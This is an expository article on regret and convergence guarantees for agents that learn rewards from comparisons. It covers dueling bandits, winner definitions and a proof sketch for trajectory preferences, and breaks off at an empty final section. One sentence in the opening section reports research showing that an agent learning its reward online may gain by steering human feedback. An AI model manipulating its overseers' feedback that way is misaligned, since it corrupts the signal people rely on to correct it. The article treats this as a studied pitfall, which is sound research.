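# Convergence and regret guarantees for agents that learn their reward while acting

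## What does it mean to learn a reward while acting, and what does a guarantee promise?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. In the textbook version, a designer writes a reward function, which is a rule that scores states, actions or whole trajectories (the sequence of states and actions in one run), and the agent receives these scores as it acts. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives driving and robotics as examples. Users there have trouble both putting numbers on what they want and demonstrating it, and a badly chosen rule can give high scores to behaviour nobody wanted. A passenger may still be able to tell which of two rides was better.

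An agent that isn't given its reward function has to learn it from comparisons, ratings, corrections or observed behaviour. If its actions have consequences while it is still learning, it loses some reward through early ignorance. Researchers try to bound that loss mathematically and to state the conditions under which the learning succeeds at all.

### The learning loop

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, study a version in which the agent chooses two policies each round (rules that pick an action in each situation) and runs both to produce two trajectories. A feedback source (the person, group or model whose judgements the agent learns from) compares the trajectories and returns a single bit indicating which was better. The agent then revises its estimate of the hidden score and chooses two new policies. It never observes the score and cannot ask for it. The loop is the same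 when the feedback is a numerical rating, or a correction that gives a better action, instead of a bit.

Every trajectory the agent runs counts toward its regret, including those it runs only to gather information. When the agent asks which of two trajectories is better, it learns only from the difference between them, as Novoseller and colleagues stress. If both contain the same states and actions, the answer carries no information about the reward, however good or bad the trajectories were.

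Much practical work avoids this tension by learning the reward first and optimising for it afterwards. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) takes the language model InstructGPT as the typical case. Labellers rank answers that existing models have produced, developers fit a reward model to the rankings, and then they train the language model to score well on the fitted reward. Bad answers do little damage during the first stage. The drawback is that the later training may lead the model to give answers the labellers never ranked.

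Zhu and colleagues show how serious this can be, even when the true reward is linear in d known features. With n comparisons, the error of the usual estimate shrinks like √(d/n). Yet on some problems, the policy that maximises the estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large n is. Both results can hold because the error is weighted by the data. The estimate is good for the kinds of options people compared but can be badly off for the rest, and maximising it favours options whose reward it overestimates. Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of options that the data cover poorly. An agent that learns while acting can also try those options and ask for feedback.

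Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that an agent that learns its reward while maximising it may gain by steering the human's feedback. Regret theory mostly sets this problem aside by assuming a hidden reward that the agent's actions cannot alter.

### Bandits, decision processes and regret

The simplest setting is the bandit, named after a row of slot machines. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of K options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward from that arm alone. In a medical example from *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the arms are treatments and each round brings a new patient.

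In a Markov decision process, actions also affect which state comes next. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. An action can therefore be worth taking for the states it leads to. In many theorems, the interaction is divided into episodes of H steps, and the environment is reset after each one. The value of a policy is the average total reward it collects per episode.

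Regret compares what the agent earned with what a stated benchmark would have earned over the same rounds. In the bandit the benchmark is the best single arm. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, μ⋆ for the highest of these averages, and a_t for the arm chosen in round t. Then

$$R(T) = \mu^\star T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose the best treatment cures 70% of patients and another cures 50%. An agent that gives the inferior one to 40 of its first 100 patients has a regret of 40 × 0.2 = 8 cures. For episodes the formula is the same with policies in place of arms: add up, over all episodes, the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy in use. When each round involves two policies, Pacchiano and colleagues charge the agent for the average of the two shortfalls:

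$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2s(\pi^\star) - s(\pi_t^1) - s(\pi_t^2)}{2},$$

where s is the hidden score, π⋆ the policy with the highest expected score, and the other two are the policies the agent ran in round t. Since s is hidden, the agent cannot calculate its own regret. Only the mathematician who analyses it can, and only as a bound.

### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison is useful only if there is some assumption about how judgements relate to rewards. The usual one is a link function, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that the person prefers one option to the other. With the logistic curve as link function, this is the Bradley–Terry model:

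$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(\tau_1) - s(\tau_2))}}.$$

If one trajectory has a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, the person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so we can learn only the difference between scores from comparisons, not their absolute levels. Small differences also take many comparisons to detect. With a gap of 0.1, the person prefers the higher-scoring trajectory about 52.5% of the time, and it takes roughly 1,600 comparisons for that excess over 50% to reach two standard errors.

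Novoseller and colleagues list some alternatives to the logistic curve. A noiseless link always favours the better option. A linear link makes the probability rise in proportion to the difference. Their proof uses the linear link, although their algorithm can run with others. The logistic curve has a "temperature" that sets how erratic the person is, and halving it raises the 73% in the example to 88%. An agent with the wrong temperature will misjudge how large the differences are, even if it ranks the options correctly.

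### Deciding what to try next

Many reward functions can fit a limited number of answers, and a confidence set contains those that fit the feedback at a chosen confidence level. For one bandit arm with numerical rewards, the set is an interval around the average so far. In Slivkins' version, its half-width after n trials is √(2 ln T / n), which for T = 10,000 is 0.43 after 100 trials and 0.14 after 1,000. For comparisons, Pacchiano and colleagues find the weights that make the answers so far most probable, then take an ellipsoid around them. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the agent has compared trajectories that differ, and wide elsewhere. It also has to be wider where the logistic curve is flat, because a person who is almost certain to prefer one option reveals little about how much better it is.

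Optimism means acting as if the most favourable reward in the confidence set were true. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.6 over 1,000 trials and arm B 0.5 over 100. The upper ends of their intervals are 0.74 and 0.93, so an optimistic agent tries B. Either B turns out to be good, or its interval shrinks and the agent goes back to A. As long as the intervals contain the true averages, the chosen arm's upper end is at least that of the best arm, which is at least μ⋆. The chosen arm's true average is at most two half-widths below its upper end, so the loss in that round is at most two half-widths. Half-widths shrink like 1/√n, and the sum of 1/√n over N trials is about 2√N. Adding up over the arms gives regret of order √(KT ln T). Slivkins reports that Audibert and Bubeck later removed the logarithm, which leaves √(KT) and matches the best rate any algorithm can achieve in the worst case.

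Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after the author who proposed it in 1933, uses a random draw instead of an upper bound. The agent keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, draws one at random, does whatever would be best under that reward function, and updates the distribution with the result. Novoseller and colleagues draw twice in each round, once for each trajectory in the comparison, and each draw covers both the reward and the way the environment behaves. The draws vary while the agent is unsure, which makes it explore, and they become more alike as the distribution narrows. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) describes the guarantees for posterior sampling as generally slightly weaker than those for optimism, but its practical performance as often better. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025)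 uses randomised exploration for comparisons of trajectories because optimistic methods are hard to compute. Bayesian guarantees, including that of Novoseller and colleagues, bound the average regret over problems drawn from the agent's prior, so regret can be much higher on an individual problem that the prior treats as rare.

### How much the rate matters

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero. Sublinear rates vary widely. The factor of 2 in the first three rows only makes the rows comparable.

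| Growth of regret | Regret at T = 10,000 | Average loss per round | A typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ln T | about 18 | 0.0018 | Exploration that adapts to results, with a clear gap between the best arm and the rest |
| 2√T | 200 | 0.02 | Exploration that adapts to results, in the worst case |
| 2T^(2/3) | about 928 | 0.093 | A fixed phase of exploration, then commitment |
| 0.1T | 1,000 | 0.1 | Permanent use of an arm that is 0.1 worse than the best |

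The third row comes from a trade-off over how long to explore. If the agent explores for N rounds, it can lose about N during them and about 1/√N in every round afterwards. The total, about N + T/√N, is smallest when N is around T^(2/3). At 10,000 rounds this is hardly better than never learning, because the third row's total falls below the fourth's only after 8,000 rounds. At a million rounds the totals for the four rows are about 28, 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000.

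The first two rows are compatible. No algorithm beats √T in the worst case, but the same optimistic algorithm also has a logarithmic bound that depends on the gap between the best arm and each other arm. This bound is of order ln T divided by the gap. With one inferior arm and T = 10,000, that is about 18 for a gap of 0.5 and about 300 for a gap of 0.03. For much smaller gaps, the formula keeps growing but the actual loss falls again, since picking the wrong arm every time would lose only the gap times T. The worst case is a gap just small enough to be hard to detect within the time available, which depends on T.

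The constants in a guarantee matter as much as the exponents. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) proves regret of order √(H³SAT) for a process with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in total. With 100 states, 10 actions and episodes of 10 steps, this is 1,000√T. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent cannot lose more than T in T steps, and the bound is uninformative until T passes one million. The theorem also has a further term, omitted here, which is a billion for these numbers. Later work improved on this. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the settled rate for finite problems as about SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. In the same example, an error of 1 out of a possible 10 still takes on the order of a million episodes, and both results assume that the agent sees its rewards.

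### Four kinds of guarantee

The claim that an agent "provably learns" what people want can mean any of four things. Convergence in the limit means that the gap between the best policy and the one in use tends to zero, with no bound on how long this takes. Sublinear cumulative regret means that the sum of those gaps over T rounds grows more slowly than T. A sample complexity bound gives the number of rounds, trajectories or queries (single requests for feedback) that the agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Accuracy of the learned reward is about the reward estimate and need not involve any policy.

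Convergence implies sublinear regret, because the average of a sequence that tends to zero also tends to zero, but it does not imply a useful rate. For example, if the gap in round t is 1/ln t, the agent converges, but its regret after 10,000 rounds is about 1,250, which is more than in the last row of the table.

The reverse does not hold. An agent could act perfectly except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it takes the worst available action and adds 1 to its regret. Its regret after T rounds would be about √T, half the value in the second row of the table, but it would never stop making these mistakes. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove that regret bounds have this limitation and give a medical example, in which an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. Because regret is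 a sum, many mild side effects can also produce the same total as a few disastrous outcomes.

Low regret does produce a good policy to hand over at the end, if we pick one of the past rounds at random and keep the policy from that round. The expected shortfall of that policy is exactly the average regret. With regret of 2√T and T = 10,000, this is 0.02, and by Markov's inequality the shortfall is below 0.2 with probability at least 90%. Getting it below 0.1 with the same confidence takes 40,000 rounds. In general, regret of order √T becomes a sample complexity of order 1/ε², and regret of order T^(2/3) becomes 1/ε³. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that this conversion does not carry over directly to the sharper regret bounds that depend on the gaps of a particular problem. Slivkins notes that keeping the last arm played, instead of a random one, does not work in general,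 which is why Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for their final policy.

Converting a sample complexity guarantee into a regret guarantee weakens it more. An agent can explore until it has a policy within ε of the best and then commit to it, but balancing the loss from exploring against the loss after committing gives regret of order T^(2/3). Dann and colleagues show that a sample complexity of order 1/ε² guarantees nothing better. If ε stays fixed while T grows, regret can grow linearly, because many algorithms stop learning once they are within ε of the best, and one that settles at ε/2 below it loses that amount in every later round.

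Dann and colleagues use a stricter definition of sample complexity, which bounds the number of episodes over the agent's whole life in which its policy is worse than the best by more than ε. Under this definition, no algorithm can have both a finite bound for small ε and sublinear expected regret on every bandit. To keep its expected regret sublinear on every bandit, an agent has to retry each arm forever, and retrying a bad arm counts as an error. They propose a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which bounds the number of errors for all values of ε at once with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm that meets it with the usual 1/ε² dependence converges, has a sample complexity bound for every ε, and has regret of order √T, all with that probability. It still can't keep its expected regret sublinear on every bandit, because it has a finite bound on its errors for every ε. The √T bound can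 fail with probability up to δ, and the regret may then be linear.

Reward accuracy is a somewhat different kind of guarantee. If an estimate is within ε of the truth for every arm, then the arm that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the best arm, because the estimate can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. The construction of Zhu and colleagues shows what happens when the estimate is accurate only on average over the data. Low regret does not require an accurate reward estimate and tends to work against one. An agent with low regret plays a bad arm only about ln T divided by the square of the gap times, so it learns that the arm is bad but not precisely how bad. Someone who wants to reuse the learned reward elsewhere therefore needs a guarantee of reward accuracy rather than a regret bound.

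### What every theorem fixes in advance

All of these results depend on choices the theorist makes before the agent acts, such as the benchmark. Regret against the best of K treatments can be zero even when all K are poor. The choice of objective can also change the rate. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites work in which regret grows only as log T, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it cannot grow more slowly than √T. Those results measure loss on an objective that includes a penalty for departing from a fixed, known reference policy, so the lower rate does not mean that the agent learns what people want in fewer rounds.

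The feedback model is another assumption. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that one set of weights on known features determines the probability of every answer through a logistic curve. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a person who tires or misunderstands the question, or a group whose members want different things.

The reward must also stay fixed. In the basic bandit, each arm's rewards come from the same distribution in every round, and the true weights in the comparison model never change. For changing preferences, theorists can use dynamic regret, a measure in which the benchmark may change from round to round.

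Finally, the theorist decides whether to assume that mistakes can be undone. Episodic theorems assume a reset. Results on the long-run average reward have no reset, but they commonly make an assumption with a similar effect. In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) require that under every policy the influence of the starting state fades geometrically, by a factor of four in each "mixing time", so that less than a thousandth of it remains after five. This rules out traps, which are states from which the loss can never be recovered. The bandit also assumes that mistakes can be undone, though this is easy to miss because the assumption is so natural there. The next patient arrives in the same condition whatever happened to the last one, so each use of the worst treatment in the trial loses at most one unit of reward.

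## How fast can an agent learn from comparisons of single choices?

The simplest problem of learning from comparisons has K options and no states or trajectories. In each round, the agent shows a user two options and learns which one the user prefers. A K × K matrix describes the users completely. Its entry P(i, j) is the probability that option i wins a duel against option j, so P(j, i) = 1 − P(i, j) and P(i, i) = 1/2. The agent doesn't know the matrix, which most of the theory assumes is fixed.

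Researchers call this problem the dueling bandit. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues; journal article 2012) introduced the version with K options. In its example, a search engine has K ranking methods and must find the best one for a new customer. The engine can merge the results of two methods into one list and record which method's results the user clicks.

### Why regret counts both options

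With no rewards to add up, Yue and colleagues measure loss by the preference probabilities themselves. Write b⋆ for the best option and x_t and y_t for the two that the agent shows in round t. Up to a factor of two, their regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \frac{P(b^\star, x_t) + P(b^\star, y_t)}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \right].$$

The fraction is the share of users who would prefer the best option to one picked at random from the pair. Both options count because the user gets both, as in the merged list of search results.

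The agent therefore incurs no regret only when it compares the best option with itself, and it learns nothing from that comparison because each side is equally likely to win. In an ordinary bandit, the agent keeps learning about the best option while choosing it.

Weak regret is a more lenient measure that counts only the better of the two options chosen. Hilgendorf (2018) considers it more appropriate when the worse option does no real harm to the pair (*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*). The agent can then keep its favourite as one option and test challengers as the other, which adds no weak regret once the favourite is the best option. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* proves that expected weak regret can stay constant however long the agent runs. If regret counts both options, it must grow like K log T in the worst case.

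### When one option beats all the others

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with probability above one half. Yue and colleagues assume much more than the existence of a Condorcet winner, starting with a complete ranking of the options. They also assume that the best option beats any other at least as clearly as an option ranked between the two does, and that the margin between two options is at most the sum of the margins between each of them and any option ranked in between. The Bradley–Terry model meets all these conditions.

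The algorithm keeps one candidate and compares it with each remaining option in turn. It drops an option once it is confident that the candidate is better. If an option turns out to be better than the candidate, it becomes the new candidate, and the improved version also drops every option that was trailing the old one. When one option is left, the agent compares it with itself for the remaining rounds.

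The expected regret is of order K ln T / Δ, where Δ is the amount by which the best option's chance of beating the runner-up exceeds one half. Yue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The rate arises because it takes about ln T / Δ² duels to detect a margin of Δ, and each duel adds only about Δ to the regret, so dismissing one option adds about ln T / Δ.

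The ranking assumption helps here because the best option is the opponent that exposes a weak option fastest, and showing it adds no regret. With a Condorcet winner but no ranking, the best option may not be the most efficient opponent. *Dueling Bandits with Qualitative Feedback* (Xu, Honda and Sugiyama, 2018) restates a lower bound by Komiyama and colleagues in which each losing option has its own opponent that rules it out with the least regret. This opponent need not be the winner, because an option that loses to any other option can't be the Condorcet winner. Suppose option i loses to the winner 51% of the time and to option j 90% of the time, and the winner beats j 60% of the time. By the formula in the bound, ruling out i through duels with the winner adds about 50 ln T to the regret, while doing so through duels with j adds only about 0.3 ln T.

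### When preferences run in a circle

Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) report in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* that cases with no Condorcet winner arise regularly in search engine data, and that in realistic settings the chance of having one falls quickly as the number of options grows. When there is none, an algorithm that relies on one may never reach a decision.

This can happen even when every user has a consistent ranking. Suppose 40% of users rank three options A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 20% rank them C, A, B. A user is drawn at random each round. Each entry below is the chance that the row option beats the column option.

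| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, none of the three beats both of the others. For such cases, theorists have borrowed several other definitions of a winner from voting theory and game theory.

The Borda score of an option is its chance of beating another option picked at random. A scores (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.4, so B is the Borda winner. The Copeland winner is the option that beats the largest number of others, by whatever margin. Here each option beats exactly one, so all three tie. (Without a Condorcet winner, and with no evenly matched pairs, it takes at least five options for the Copeland winner to be unique.)

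*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of options that beats or ties every alternative. In the example, the mixture shows A with probability 0.6 and B and C with probability 0.2 each. It beats B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.5, and its probabilities of beating A and C are also 0.5.

Different behaviours count as mistakes under the three definitions. In the next table, von Neumann regret is the share of users who would have preferred the best single alternative, minus one half, summed over rounds.

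| Shown in both places for 10,000 rounds | Borda regret | Copeland regret | von Neumann regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Always B | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Always C | 2,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| The 60/20/20 mixture | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with no Copeland regret could show C forever, although 80% of users prefer B to C. An agent with no Borda regret shows B forever, although 60% prefer A to B. The mixture avoids any such majority preference for another option, but only by showing C to some users.

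The Borda winner also depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add an option D that loses to A 90% of the time and to B and C 60% of the time. Although D loses to every other option, adding it changes the Borda winner from B to A, with scores of about 0.63 for A and 0.60 for B. The von Neumann mixture does not change. The Borda winner can even differ from the Condorcet winner. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B always beats C, then A scores 0.51 and B about 0.75.

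### Rates for Copeland and von Neumann winners

Counting every option's wins requires a verdict on each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and earlier algorithms for the Copeland winner had regret of order K² log T. Zoghi and colleagues reduce this to K² + K log T with one algorithm and K log K log T with another, if the number of Copeland winners and the number of losses each of them suffers stay bounded. The agent can avoid a full count because, to rule an option out, it only has to show that the option loses to more opponents than a Copeland winner does. The first algorithm therefore keeps a short list of the opponents that have beaten each option and compares it with those again. In that algorithm's bound, K² remains the larger term until log T exceeds K, which with 200 options happens only when T has 87 digits.

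These rates assume that no pair is evenly matched, and the bound for the first algorithm grows like 1/Δ² as the relevant margins shrink. The Copeland score jumps when a probability crosses one half. If that jump decides the winner, telling 50.1% from 49.9% can matter as much as telling 90% from 10%. Putting 50.1% two standard errors away from one half takes about a million duels. So there is no useful worst-case rate. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) note in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* that the Copeland winner is learnable only if there is a gap.

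The von Neumann winner needs no gap. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes how Dudík and colleagues run two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, in a setting where the agent also sees some context before it chooses. Without context, the argument takes a few lines. One copy picks x_t, the other picks y_t, and whichever wins the duel earns 1. Let R be a bound on each copy's expected regret. If the first copy had played a fixed option i throughout, it would have earned ΣP(i, y_t) on average, so it really earned at least that minus R. Likewise the second copy earned at least ΣP(i, x_t) − R. But exactly one copy wins each duel, so together they earned T. Therefore

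$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \frac{P(i, x_t) + P(i, y_t)}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \right] \le R.$$

This holds on average for every option i. If there is a Condorcet winner, we can take i to be that option, and the left-hand side becomes regret as Yue and colleagues define it.

The derivation above needs only a bandit algorithm whose regret bound holds against an opponent that keeps changing its behaviour, since each copy faces another learner. Hilgendorf gives a bound of order √(KT log K) for Exp3, a standard choice. Two copies of Exp3 therefore have regret of that order against a Condorcet or von Neumann winner, whatever the margins. Saha and colleagues cite a result by Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot that √(KT) is the best possible rate, up to logarithms, in a related problem where every preference comes from an underlying utility. The derivation would still hold without changes if the matrix were different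 in every round.

### Why Borda regret is harder

Saha and colleagues study Borda regret when an adversary fixes a matrix for each round in advance. The benchmark is the single option with the highest total Borda score over all rounds. They prove that regret of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3) is unavoidable, and their algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

The lower bound holds even when the matrix never changes. In its construction, half the options are good and half are bad. Two options from the same half are evenly matched, and a good option beats a bad one with probability 0.9. The exception is one good option, unknown to the agent in advance, which beats each bad one with probability 0.9 + ε and is therefore the Borda winner.

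A duel between two good options adds little regret, but its outcome is always a coin toss, so it doesn't help the agent find the best one. To do that, the agent has to compare good options with bad ones. The good options score about 0.7 and the bad ones about 0.3, so each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret, however small ε is. The agent needs about K/ε² of these duels. With fewer, it probably settles on the wrong good option and adds about ε to the regret in every round. Up to constants, the regret is therefore at least the smaller of K/ε² and εT, and the adversary maximizes this bound by setting ε to about (K/T)^(1/3).

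With a ranking, the agent could separate close rivals with little regret by comparing them with each other. Here the informative comparisons are with options users dislike, and earlier exploration doesn't reduce the regret from later exploration. Every good option in this matrix is a von Neumann winner because it beats or ties everything. An agent with that benchmark could pick any of them and have nothing left to learn, so the extra regret comes from having to separate options that only the Borda score distinguishes.

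The algorithm of Saha and colleagues draws both options independently from the same distribution, q. If option i beats option j, it credits i with 1/(K q(i) q(j)), which makes the average credit equal to the Borda score, apart from a harmless shift. The credits vary widely when q(j) is small, so the agent picks options uniformly at random with a small probability γ. With learning rate η, the proof adds up three losses: about γT from the random picks, ln K / η from not knowing at the start which options are good, and ηKT/γ from the noise in the credits. For an ordinary bandit algorithm, the last term is ηKT, and balancing it against ln K / η gives √(KT ln K). Dividing by γ makes the last term larger, and the best balance of all three gives regret of at most 6(K ln K)^(1/3)T^(2/3). For ten options and a million rounds, about 3% of the picks are random and the bound is about 170,000.

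A fixed gap helps less than it does in the ordinary bandit. If the best option's average Borda score is always at least Δ above the rest, the optimal regret is of order K/Δ² up to logarithmic factors, compared with K/Δ for numerical rewards. The algorithm that achieves this shows random pairs until one option is clearly ahead, then shows only that option. Its regret bound has a leading factor of 64, and with ten options, a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until T passes about 1.3 million.

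The table below leaves out all such constants and uses K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and Δ = 0.1. The benchmarks measure loss in different units, so only the growth rates are strictly comparable.

| Benchmark and assumption | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner, complete ranking, gap Δ | K ln T / Δ | 1,400 |
| Condorcet or von Neumann winner, no gap | √(KT ln K) | 4,800 |
| Copeland winner, gap Δ | K ln T / Δ² | 14,000 |
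| Borda winner, gap Δ | K ln T / Δ² | 14,000 |
| Borda winner, no gap | K^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 21,500 |

Whether regret counts both options matters a great deal. If it counted only the first, the agent could draw the second at random and treat each win as a reward whose average is the Borda score. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* that any good bandit algorithm would then have regret of order √T. When both count, drawing the second at random adds a constant amount of regret in every round. Hilgendorf obtains √(KT log K) for Borda regret that counts only the better option, even with changing matrices.

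Wu and colleagues ask whether known features of the options help when K is large. They give each pair of options a vector of d features and assume that a link function turns a weighted sum of these features into the probability that one option beats the other. This removes the direct dependence on K but doesn't change the exponent of T. Their lower bound is of order d^(2/3)T^(2/3), and an algorithm that explores for a fixed phase and then commits matches it up to logarithmic factors. When the number of options isn't exponentially large in d, the rate improves to (d log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3). With a million options and ten features, the factor in front of T^(2/3) is about 5, compared with 100 for an agent that ignores the features.

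### What comparisons lack that numbers have

Xu and colleagues study an agent that shows one option per round and gets a rating such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" or "relevant". They define regret as in dueling bandits, by the probability that one option's rating would beat another's. The agent can work out these probabilities from the K options' separate rating distributions, without comparing two options directly. On some problems, their algorithm for the Condorcet winner outperforms every algorithm that turns the ratings into duels by an arbitrarily large factor.

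For example, suppose one medicine never causes side effects and another does so in 1% of patients. Most comparisons between them are ties, which are settled by a coin toss, so the better medicine wins 50.5% of duels. It takes about 40,000 duels for that win rate to be two standard errors above one half. If 500 patients instead rated the second medicine, about five would report side effects.

Ratings also reduce Borda regret to order log T for fixed distributions. But the agent must keep trying options it believes are bad, because their ratings help determine which good option wins. Xu and colleagues prove that posterior sampling can try these options too rarely, and that its regret then grows like a power of T on some problems.

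Learning from comparisons need not be slow, however. If each option has a hidden score and the answers follow a Bradley–Terry model, the option with the highest score is the winner under every definition. Wu and colleagues cite an algorithm by Saha with regret of order d√T for this case when the score is linear in each option's own features. Most of the extra difficulty comes from preferences that no single score can explain.

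Assuming a score settles which option counts as the winner without anyone having decided it. Suppose an agent fits a Bradley–Terry model to the three groups of users above, after many duels spread equally over the three pairs. The best fit ranks the options by their total wins, which is the Borda order, so B comes first. If the agent never compares B with C, the results for the other two pairs fit a score exactly, and the best fit puts C first, then A, then B, even though 80% of users prefer B to C.

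## How is a regret bound proved when people compare whole trajectories?

There are far too many trajectories to compare every pair. Ten states, two actions and five steps already give 3.2 million trajectories. The agent also can't choose a trajectory directly, because it only picks a policy, and the trajectory that results depends partly on the environment's randomness. Theorists therefore assume each trajectory has a hidden score that depends on a modest number of known features. The proof by Pacchiano and colleagues is a good example, since much of it recurs in later work.

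### What the proof assumes

A known map φ turns each trajectory τ into a vector of d features, and the score is a weighted sum of them, s(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), w⋆⟩. For a taxi ride, the features might be the journey time and the worst jolt. The theorem allows both features, even though the worst jolt, unlike journey time, isn't a sum over the steps of the ride. After one severe jolt, smaller ones no longer lower the score, so the best way to drive depends on the whole ride so far. The benchmark is therefore the best policy that can use the full history.

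The agent knows the features, a bound W on the length of the weight vector w⋆, and a bound B on the length of any feature vector. It also knows that the answers follow a Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights. In the first of the two theorems it knows the transition probabilities as well, so it can calculate the average features φ(π) of any policy π. The episode length H doesn't appear explicitly in this theorem, but B may grow in proportion to H when the features are sums over steps.

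### From answers to a confidence set

Let x_i be the difference between the feature vectors of the two trajectories in comparison i, and let o_i be 1 if the person preferred the first and 0 otherwise. With σ for the logistic curve, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the w that solves

$$\sum_i o_i x_i = \sum_i \sigma(\langle x_i, w\rangle)\, x_i + \lambda w.$$

Without its last term, this equation would make the predicted wins match the observed wins in every feature direction. That term comes from a small penalty that stops the weights from growing without limit. If the solution is longer than W, the agent replaces it with the vector of length at most W whose predictions are closest to those of the original solution. ŵ_t denotes the resulting vector.

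The answers reveal win probabilities, whereas regret is about scores. To turn an error in a probability into an error in a score, we divide by the slope of the logistic curve. At a score difference of 0 the slope is 1/4, so an error of 0.01 in the probability becomes 0.04 in the score. At a difference of 3 the slope is about 0.045, and the same error becomes 0.22. The constant κ is the largest such multiplier:

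$$\kappa = \max_z \frac{1}{\sigma'(z)},$$

where z ranges over the score differences that W and B allow. It is never below 4, and it grows exponentially with the largest score difference.

In the proof, κ enters through the matrix

$$V_t = \kappa\lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top,$$

which records how much the agent has compared in each direction. If we replace the true weights by some other w, the right-hand side of the likelihood equation changes by a matrix times (w − w⋆). That matrix is at least V_t/κ, because every slope is at least 1/κ. A bound on the error in predicted wins therefore becomes a bound on the error in the weights once we multiply it by κ. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round,

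$$\lVert w^\star - \hat w_t \rVert_{V_t} \le 2\kappa\beta_t, \qquad \beta_t = \sqrt{\lambda}\,W + \sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\delta} + 2d\log\left(1 + \tfrac{tB}{\kappa\lambda d}\right)}.$$

Here ‖v‖_V means √(vᵀVv), so the inequality describes an ellipsoid around ŵ_t. For any feature difference x, the error in the estimated score difference is at most 2κβ_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}. After n comparisons with the same x, the norm ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} is at most 1/√n.

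The person compares trajectories, but the agent chooses policies, which it judges by their average features. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore build a second matrix V̄_t in the same way from the average features. They show that, with high probability, V̄_t is at most twice V_t plus a term of order B²d log T. This step adds α = 20BW√(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)) to the multiplier. Up to constant factors, the agent's error in comparing two policies is then at most γ_t times the norm of the difference in their average features, where γ_t = κβ_t + α and the norm is weighted by the inverse of V̄_t.

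### Choosing the two policies

A policy π remains a candidate if no rival's estimated lead over it exceeds this margin of error. In symbols, every policy π′ must satisfy

$$\langle \phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi'), \hat w_t\rangle + \gamma_t \lVert \phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\rVert \ge 0.$$

The best policy π⋆ always passes this test if the error bound holds, because its true lead over any other policy is at least zero and the estimated lead is off by at most the margin. The agent picks the two candidate policies whose feature difference has the largest norm, which is the pair whose relative merit is most uncertain. It runs each once and asks which trajectory was better.

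The loss from the first policy then satisfies

$$s(\pi^\star) - s(\pi_t^1) \le 2\gamma_t\lVert\phi(\pi^\star) - \phi(\pi_t^1)\rVert \le 2\gamma_t\lVert\phi(\pi_t^1) - \phi(\pi_t^2)\rVert.$$

The first inequality holds because π_t¹ is a candidate, so the estimated lead of π⋆ over it is at most one margin, and the true lead exceeds the estimated lead by at most another margin. The second inequality holds because π⋆ and π_t¹ are both candidates and the agent chose the two candidates that are furthest apart. The same bound applies to the second policy, and so to the average of the two losses.

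### Adding up the losses

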